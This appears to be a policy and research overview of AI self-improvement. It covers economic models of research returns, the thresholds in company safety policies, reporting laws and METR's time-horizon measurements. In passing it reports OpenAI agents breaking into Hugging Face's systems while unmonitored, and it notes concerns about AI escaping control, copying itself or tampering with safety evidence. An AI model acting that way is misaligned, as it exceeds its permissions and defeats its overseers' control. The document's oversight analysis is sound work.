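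Even perfect data might not settle the question, because the equation was designed for whole economies, where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. In an intelligence explosion, the number of researchers could grow a hundredfold within months. Ho and Whitfill point out that under the equation, software could improve almost instantly with enough researchers, but in reality those researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

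### Experiments need chips

The equation for software quality also leaves out the chips that researchers use to test their ideas. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher could run fewer experiments.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research budgets on computing. Under a standard formula in which labour can partly make up for a lack of computing, the relevant value of r is then a third as large. This puts all their central estimates below 1 and lowers the top of the interval for language models from 3.21 to about 1.07.

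How much the shortage matters depends on how easily researchers can do without experiments. They might think harder about which ones to run, or learn from small tests what will work in large models. But some ideas may need a test at nearly full size. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily researchers can do without experiments from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

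Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far companies shift from labour to computing when labour becomes relatively more expensive. If the elasticity is above 1, plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce computing, and an explosion depends on r as before. If it is below 1, extra labour eventually achieves almost nothing without more computing. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as research advances, which they consider fairly implausible.

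Whitfill and Wu's two estimates conflict. Computing became much cheaper relative to pay, and companies bought much more of it per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. But models also became much larger, so an experiment at close to full size required more computing. When they counted how many of these large experiments a company could run, the elasticity was about zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace such experiments at all.

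With 27 observations, one for each company in each year, the data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. If this proportion changed a lot over the years, both estimates could be wrong.

A shortage of computing power might stop an explosion only after a very large acceleration. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an online post, works through a formula with an elasticity of about 0.83, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress at most about 30 times. At that limit, a year's progress would take less than two weeks.

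### Data and tasks that resist automation

AI could also run short of material to learn from. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Training on automatically checked answers helps avoid this problem in mathematics, programming and much of AI research, but progress in biology may depend more on slow and expensive experiments.

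Tasks that AI cannot do are another obstacle. If AI did 90% of the work on a project instantly and people had to do the rest at their usual speed, the project would finish ten times as fast, and faster AI would make no further difference. To speed it up again, AI would have to take over some of the remaining 10%.

Tadepalli builds this into his model because he thinks the usual equation treats researchers as too interchangeable. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's version, AI has to become both more capable, so that people have less work left to do, and more efficient, so that the same chips can do more of the work it has taken over. People become the bottleneck if only efficiency improves, while a company whose AI improves only in capability has to spread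 the same computing power over more and more tasks.

He estimates the returns to efficiency at 1.07 and the returns to capability at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1. This happened in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against reading that as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from the past.

The capability estimate is probably the weaker of the two. It uses METR's time horizon, the task length at which AI succeeds half the time, and assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. On that assumption, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. But the agents in Salvaggio's example failed because they pursued bad ideas, a problem of judgement that may have little to do with task length.

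Tadepalli's result nonetheless shows that progress can keep accelerating even if research is never fully automated, provided the human share shrinks fast enough. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of the wider economy, where AI also helps to improve other technologies and higher output pays for more research. In one simulation, companies automate all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. These models show that a few tasks reserved for people need not stop an explosion, but not which tasks will resist automation or for how long.

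### The time it takes to go round the loop

Training a leading model can take three months or more. In the example with r at 1.39, the third doubling of software quality takes less time than that, and the ninth takes about two weeks. A company could keep up if each new model brought several doublings at once, or if it could keep improving a model without training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues don't know how far either approach would work.

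Ord defines the generation time as the time taken by one pass through the feedback loop, and shows that it determines how extreme an explosion can be. The usual equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each gain immediately helped produce the next. In practice, somebody has to develop an improvement, test it and put it to use before it can help with further research.

If each round of self-improvement takes at least a fixed amount of time, AI can complete only a limited number of rounds in a year. Growth can be faster than exponential, because each round may bring a larger improvement than the last. But if each improvement is finite, the total improvement in a year will be finite too.

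Capability could become infinite by a particular date only if the generation time shrank towards zero quickly enough. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If the second round instead takes half a year, the third a third of a year, the fourth a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit. The improvements can also get smaller, as long as they would eventually add up to more than any finite amount.

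Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. He considers it plausible that growth would speed up as AI replaced slow human steps, settle at a much faster but steady percentage rate once the loop could not get any shorter, and finally level off. The phase of steady percentage growth could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast, it would produce a decade of ordinary progress every year.

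### Self-sustaining acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power for training. This definition doesn't depend on infinite growth or full automation. The paper avoids "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it in so many ways, as two of its authors explain in a note for METR (2026).

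Suppose software quality rises by 1% while all outside inputs stay the same. If the speed of further improvement rises by more than 1%, the percentage growth rate goes up and progress accelerates. If it rises by exactly 1%, growth continues at a steady percentage rate, and if it rises by less, growth gradually fades. The speed rises by 1.39% in the example where r is 1.39, and it also happens to rise by 0.69% in the example where r is 0.69.

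Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how close AI research was to the threshold. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Given their figures for software progress and research effort, acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive to meet the threshold.

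Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic had when it launched its coding agent in February 2025. At that time, AI had no clearly measurable benefit for engineers. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, while an average of 15% per point would require a gain of more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain.

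They concluded that acceleration was not yet sustaining itself but that the feedback seemed to be getting stronger. But an average can hide a recent change. If the first eight points had each raised productivity by only 3%, the other eight would each have had to raise it by more than 15% to reach the same fourfold total. In that case Anthropic would already have passed the threshold, even though the average suggested it had not.

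A real acceleration can also run out. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress can be rapid at first, but AI can never cut the total cost by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also consider a lasting acceleration confined to programming, mathematics and other easily checked work, with much slower progress in the rest of the economy. According to METR's note, there is no overwhelming evidence for any of these limits, so a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

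### A reproduction number for AI research

An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* applies the same idea to gains in research ability. Its recursive reproduction number is

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the fraction of this benefit that survives testing, review and the other steps before a new model is in use, and σ (sigma) is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. A small gain in ability leads to larger gains in later rounds of development if R is above 1, and its effect dies away if R is below 1.

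Suppose, with invented numbers, that an improvement could make a company's later research 6% more productive, but half of that benefit is lost because people take too long to review what AI produces. Suppose the improvement also makes further progress 4% harder, so R is 3/4, or 0.75. If the company reorganises its reviews so that 80% of the benefit survives, R rises to 4.8/4, or 1.2, and crosses the threshold without the AI becoming any more intelligent.

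In the simplest version of the model, spending more on chips or staff speeds up progress without changing R, so a rich company can advance quickly while staying below the threshold. Its progress then depends on continued outside spending, whereas gains above the threshold build on themselves.

An industry can also cross the threshold when no single company has. Suppose two similar companies copy each other's ideas or hire people who know about them. An improvement at either company has a reproduction number of 0.7 through that company's own later research and 0.4 through its rival's. Each company alone is below 1, but the two together reach 1.1. An assessor who examined them separately could correctly find that neither had crossed the threshold and still miss that the industry had.

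R can also fall back below 1 as the best ideas run out, and stay there until somebody finds a new approach that opens up more. This resembles the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe. In both cases, even a temporary acceleration could bring large advances.

### Why the threshold makes a difficult warning sign

The same model could be above the threshold at a company that quickly puts good ideas to use and below it at one where those ideas wait for months. A model's score on an intelligence test therefore can't show that AI research has crossed the threshold.

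Outsiders also lack much of the information needed to calculate r. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research. The usual way of estimating r is to divide the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. This is accurate only while progress is fairly steady, so the estimate would become unreliable just as AI began to change the pace of progress.

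The start of self-sustaining acceleration would probably be hard to notice. If the reproduction number were 1.05, an extra gain in ability would grow by at most 5% with each round of development, and ordinary variation between models could easily hide that. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about how research works, because returns may change later. He still counts high returns as some evidence for an explosion.

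Fast progress is also weak evidence that AI research has crossed the threshold, because it can come from buying more chips, hiring more people or a one-off boost from automating a particular kind of work. The choice of measure can mislead too. Ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line, but the same improvement looks exponential when expressed as the odds of beating a fixed opponent. In principle, METR's time horizon could become infinite if AI stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task the measure covers, even if AI still lacked other abilities.

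A more informative sign would be progress speeding up by more than growth in computing and staff could explain. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and how fast their software is becoming more efficient. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times.

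These figures would help distinguish a temporary acceleration from a self-sustaining one, but a government might not be able to wait for the answer. If it needed three years to prepare, a burst of research that produced almost three years of progress in 15 months would leave it far behind, even if r stayed below 1 throughout.

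## Self-improvement thresholds in company policies and law

Even an AI company with full access to its own records would struggle to calculate its returns to research effort. The leading companies have instead written cruder thresholds into their safety policies, based on things they hope to observe, such as how fast their models improve or how many researchers a model could replace. A threshold is a warning sign that the company has promised to act on, so someone has to decide whether the company has reached it.

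Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three now have thresholds for AI that automates or speeds up AI research, but a company could cross one while staying far below another.

### Anthropic's threshold

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, the company watches for AI that could dramatically accelerate research in fields where fast progress might upset the global balance of power. Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now it evaluates only AI research, where models are probably strongest and their effect is easier to assess. It will consider the threshold met if either of these is true:

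- Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
- AI progress has dramatically accelerated, and the likely reason is the automation of AI research.

For the second condition, Anthropic has to observe or expect capabilities improving at double the rate it would expect without much help from AI. The new rate must also be double the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

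The word "double" is easy to misread. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means making two such years of progress in one, for an 81-fold gain. Reading "double" as an 18-fold gain would set the threshold at only about 1.3 times the normal pace.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, but none for AI research. In October 2024, Anthropic turned that threshold into a checkpoint for further testing and added one for AI that could significantly advance AI development. It added the new threshold partly because this ability might be an early warning that AI could automate research in other fields.

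In March 2025 Anthropic set separate thresholds for the ability to automate entry-level AI research and the ability to dramatically accelerate progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later the company rewrote the whole policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold. Anthropic now says only that an earlier or more measurable threshold may be sensible.

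The rewritten threshold referred to AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. In April Anthropic explained that it meant progress in AI's overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it clarified what would happen if AI doubled the pace of research at a company while a chip shortage halved it, so that models improved no faster than before. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the shortage might continue to offset the help from AI. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect an accelerating feedback loop. But the company's staff might understand as little of its research as staff at a company that had crossed the threshold, and they would have no threshold to warn them.

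Crossing the threshold does not in itself require Anthropic to stop training. The company plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious research on security and systematic tests of what its models tend to do. Once the threshold is crossed, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version of any published risk report that is too heavily redacted for outside researchers to judge the danger. The reviewer must comment publicly, and Anthropic will ask for these comments within 30 days.

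Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. It says developers should be able to argue convincingly that neither a powerful state nor a malicious insider, including the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. They should also show that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own, allowing for the possibility that AI has tampered with the evidence. Anthropic will not commit to meeting these standards unilaterally. If it has a model past the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development if necessary, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

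Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer ultimately decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors.

### OpenAI's threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for self-improvement. A model is at the High level if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI then has to protect the model with stronger security. A model is at the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research, which OpenAI would recognise by either of two indicators:

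- A leading indicator, an AI agent that is better at research than human scientists.
- A lagging indicator, AI that produces a new generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to o3. At the faster pace, that step would take four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

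At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that are good enough. This is the strictest requirement in the three policies. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online analysis, points out that OpenAI hasn't specified those safeguards in advance. The length of the halt would therefore depend on how soon OpenAI approved its own standard.

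OpenAI begins with automated tests that have preset warning scores. A group of its leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then considers the results and any other evidence and makes a recommendation, which senior management can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

In the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, self-improvement was part of a broader category called Model Autonomy, which also covered a model's ability to survive and copy itself outside the company. One example of a Critical ability was finding and confirming, without help, a way to halve the computing power needed for a task. In 2025 OpenAI made self-improvement a separate category because a rapid acceleration in AI development would be hard to track and its harm might be irreversible. It moved self-replication to a list of abilities that need more study.

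The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the new version, and that some praised OpenAI for publishing it at all.

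*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the fivefold threshold comes too late. If "several months" means seven, AI could make almost three years of progress before OpenAI had to act on the lagging indicator. The leading indicator might not help, since it requires AI that is already better at research than the best people. The post also criticizes OpenAI for not defining a generational improvement or a way to compare releases.

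It proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body finds that METR's time horizon has reached two months. Counting a month of work as about 167 hours, that is roughly twelve times METR's latest figure for public models, 27 hours. OpenAI would find it harder to reinterpret a number that outsiders measure. But a model could reach a long time horizon through engineering skill, without good judgement about what to research, so this threshold could also halt development when no feedback loop had started.

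### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind has changed its threshold in the opposite direction, from a number to a description. The 2024 version of its Frontier Safety Framework described AI that could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. A higher level was AI that could fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour. The September 2025 version has these two levels:

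- Acceleration, which means that people have used the model to speed up AI development and that progress has become substantially faster than in the past.
- Automation, which means that the model could do all the work of any team at Google that is trying to improve AI, at about the same total cost.

Google DeepMind runs tests to warn it when a model is approaching a level. If a model reaches one, the company's governance bodies review whether its safeguards are adequate. Since 2025, these reviews have also covered large-scale use of the model inside the company. The framework recommends stronger security at the acceleration level and stronger still at the automation level, because a thief with enough chips could use such a model to build more powerful ones. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind presents some of these measures as recommendations for the industry, arguing that they do little good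 if only one company adopts them.

"Substantially faster" can cover kinds of progress that nobody foresaw when writing the framework. It also gives Google DeepMind more freedom to decide that a particular acceleration is not substantial than it would have if the threshold were a tripling.

### A company whose progress rises 1.8-fold

In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each contribute a factor of three to a ninefold yearly gain. If a company that used to progress at this rate became 1.8 times as fast, entirely because AI helps with research, its yearly gain would rise to about 52-fold. It would make what used to be three years of progress in 20 months.

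| Policy | Speed of progress that counts | Would the company cross? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | No, unless it expects to reach a doubling |
| OpenAI, Critical level | Five times the 2024 rate for several months | No. A 20-week improvement now takes 11 weeks, and would have to take four |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level | Substantially faster than historical rates | That depends on the meaning of "substantially" |

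Google DeepMind's original threshold would also have been hard to apply in this example. If computing power still triples each year, all the extra progress must come from algorithms, which are improving 2.6 times as fast as before. That is slightly below the threefold speedup in the 2024 framework. For overall progress to double, algorithms would have to improve exactly three times as fast, so Anthropic's current threshold, which is based on overall progress, is equivalent here to Google DeepMind's original one, which was based on algorithmic progress.

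If this company's estimate of 1.8 could be wrong by 20% either way, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.2, so the company couldn't be sure whether it had crossed Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI's threshold is much less likely to be crossed by mistake, but it would not require the company to halt, however long it stayed at 1.8.

The speed of progress also doesn't show how much of the work people still do. Suppose the company's AI could replace its entire research staff, but a shortage of chips for experiments kept progress at 1.8 times the old pace. The company would cross Anthropic's threshold for replacing researchers and Google DeepMind's automation level, provided the AI was cheap enough. It might not meet OpenAI's leading indicator if the AI was only as good as its human scientists. If instead people still chose every project and AI did the engineering, the company would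 probably cross none of the thresholds for replacing researchers.

### How OpenAI applied a Critical threshold

No company has announced reaching its highest self-improvement threshold. But OpenAI has reached its Critical level in cybersecurity, where its framework also requires a halt until safeguards exist. Soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, several outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the company's models appeared to have already reached that level.

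On 7 August OpenAI determined that another model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in one kind of training for models the company intended to release. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, but smaller training runs and some work on Astra continued. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it. The company released GPT-6 Astra that month.

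The threshold led OpenAI to add monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, and to keep many research projects paused until they met stricter security rules. But a partial slowdown lasting a few weeks is less than most readers would expect from "halt further development". OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but in mid-August it was still only promising to do so.

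OpenAI's judgement had also failed at an earlier stage. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A company could make the same mistake about self-improvement, and that mistake might be harder to notice because no outside victim would raise the alarm.

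### Companies as judges of their own thresholds

Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have largely defined the thresholds for dangerous AI themselves. The companies also decide whether they have crossed these thresholds, and can rewrite them. The obvious worry is that a company will weaken a threshold when it is about to work against the company's interests.

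Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite fits that worry. The company removed the entry-level research threshold just as it was becoming hard to tell whether its models had crossed it. It also dropped its pledge to pause development if its models became too capable for its safety measures. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

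Anthropic gives other reasons for its revisions, and some are convincing. It came to think that the early forms of self-replication in its first policy were not dangerous enough to justify the safeguards they triggered. Tests that it had fixed in advance went out of date, and a policy that nobody could change would have kept them in use. Reassessing its models every three months also left too little time to improve the assessments, so it changed the interval to six months. In the same 2024 review, it disclosed that its latest assessment had been three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities.

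The argument from competition is harder to assess. Anthropic reasons that if it paused and others did not, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. This could be true, but a company could use the same reasoning to drop almost any promise that put it at a disadvantage, so outsiders cannot tell which promises it would keep under pressure. When a company revises its policy because the old test measured the wrong thing, critics can at least check whether the new test is better.

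There is also some evidence against the most cynical view. Anthropic narrowed its threshold in July 2026, but by early November it had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the part about dramatic acceleration. A company determined never to cross its threshold would have had little reason to say this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met that part.

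However, announcing self-improvement can benefit a company by making it look valuable. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned an outside report on how much AI was accelerating its research shortly before a stock-market listing in which it sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Companies may therefore have reasons both to play down self-improvement to avoid new duties and to exaggerate it to attract investors, and an independent judge is useful in either case.

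Anthropic's policy places some checks on the company's own judgment. Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. Anthropic must also show complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, who can report violations anonymously. But company officials decide whether the company has crossed the research threshold and whether a report is redacted heavily enough to require a review. OpenAI's framework provides for outside tests when the company thinks they are warranted and feasible. According to the LessWrong post, self-improvement was the only category in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 that no outside evaluator had tested.

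In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. Shared standards would make competition a weaker argument against restraint, but someone outside the companies would still need to judge whether they had complied.

### Red lines and reporting laws

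In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create new systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and help.

The Beijing red line is based on permission, not speed. The imagined company could work at 1.8 times its old pace, or ten times, without crossing the line, as long as people approved and took part in each step. It would cross the line even at the old pace if its AI could train successors unaided. The red line therefore suits concerns about losing control but does little to address concerns about having too little time to respond. It also leaves open what counts as approval, since a manager might sign off on thousands of changes without understanding them.

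By September 2026, some heads of state had issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Brakel (2026) replied with *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*. Brakel is policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI.

Legislators have so far mostly required disclosure. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from using models inside the company, and developers must regularly send the state summaries of how they assess those risks. But the law defines catastrophic risk by the deaths or damage a single incident could cause, so it would not specifically require a company to report that its research had doubled in speed.

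New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. A gradual acceleration of research is not an incident under either law, but an AI system's escape from its developer's control during that research could be.

Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories have to assess the risk of losing control of AI, and the code lists self-improvement and the automation of AI research among the relevant abilities. But the Act's duties apply mainly when a company puts a model on the European market. It is uncertain how far they cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, which is the kind most likely to be involved in self-improvement.

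Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either don't properly cover internal AI research or don't specify which indicators companies must report. Besides standard reporting, they suggest having outsiders test models before a company uses them internally, or placing auditors inside companies, much as American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants.

Chan and colleagues' further options resemble thresholds with legal force. A government could require adequate monitoring before automated research continues, or limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. They warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except one it favoured. The risk is serious for any legal threshold worded as loosely as "substantially faster".

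Laws can also make some, but not all, of a company's own promises more binding. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules, and noted that its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also addresses its legal duties in separate documents. Regulators may therefore be unable to enforce a promise about self-improvement that appears only in a company's voluntary policy.

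### A proposed ban and the problem of where to draw the line

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also outlaw AI systems with any listed "precursor" trait, so that the authorities could act before superintelligence existed.

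The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. False alarms do much more harm under a ban than under a reporting rule. A company that is wrongly told to file an extra report loses some time, but a ban on a trait that ordinary programming assistants have takes useful products away from millions of people. However, if the list of banned traits is narrow enough to spare all existing AI, the ban might take effect too late. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

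A narrower ban would still need to define recursive self-improvement. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, so a ban on using AI to build AI would stop nearly all of their work. A ban that covered only AI that builds its successor without human help would not affect any of their current work, and a company could perhaps avoid it by keeping one person involved in the process.

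The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, is trying to find a workable definition. It announced a research initiative, with an initial grant of $875,000, to address the lack of agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. According to its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, the institute found broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus about what kind. It plans to write guidance with developers and researchers.

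In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first article in a series from the project, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The configuration matters because the same model can be used in very different ways. A researcher might ask it to speed up a piece of code and then check the result. Or the model might propose changes to its own training, run the experiments on the company's chips, and have the best version carry out the next round, while people read a weekly summary.

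A regulator could ask who approves each round of self-improvement, what the system can change and whether anyone can stop it, and could check the answers without measuring how fast the company was progressing. The imagined company could then need stronger safeguards if its AI ran most of the loop alone, whether the company was progressing at 1.8 times its old pace or had not sped up at all. But a rule based only on how the loop is set up would miss a company that kept people in charge of every step and still moved too fast for governments to respond, so the rule would also need a measure of speed.

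## Tests of how much research work AI can do

A law that limited the speed of AI progress would need a way to measure that speed. One option is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes successfully 50% of the time. METR introduced this measure in March 2025, and a critic of OpenAI's policy wanted to use it as a threshold. Other tests give an AI system a small piece of AI research and score the result, or ask it which of two research proposals is better.

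### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the original 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and making a financial testing program run much faster takes eight hours. Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts. METR defined a task's length as the average time of the people who succeeded, but had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

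AI systems then attempt each task about eight times, and a program checks the results. They fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to each system's success rates:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task in human time, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, since p is exactly one half when t equals h. If a model has a horizon of one hour and β is 0.86, the curve gives these chances:

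| Time the task takes a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | 94% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 5 hours | 20% |
| 25 hours | 6% |

In this example, the model's 80% horizon is a fifth as long as its 50% horizon, about the ratio Kwa and colleagues found.

An AI with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people an hour, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. On tasks they complete, AI agents are usually several times faster than people.

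The people METR times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day of a job. When METR tried the method on changes to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and AI did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio applied to a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours, someone who knew the project well could finish in about 1.5 to 5.5 hours.

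### From one hour to 27

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds. The longest horizon then doubled roughly every seven months, reaching about an hour with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet by March 2025. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed attempts and found that newer models recovered better from mistakes. In 12 of 31 sampled failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that hadn't worked, while OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32.

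In METR's report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth per year, up from a little more than threefold at the earlier rate. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

The doubling time is more reliable than the 27-hour estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times were all too high or all too low by as much as individuals typically differ in speed, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. An error like this affects every model in the same direction, so it changes the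 level of the curve much more than its slope.

Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes in 2023, so part of the rapid growth over the next two years may have come from crossing this easier range. The growth since then is harder to explain this way.

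### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

METR's November report also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. One cause is a shortage of tasks that the best models fail at. If a model completes nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate its limit. In March 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test was nearly saturated and that she didn't take the specific number literally. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then had.

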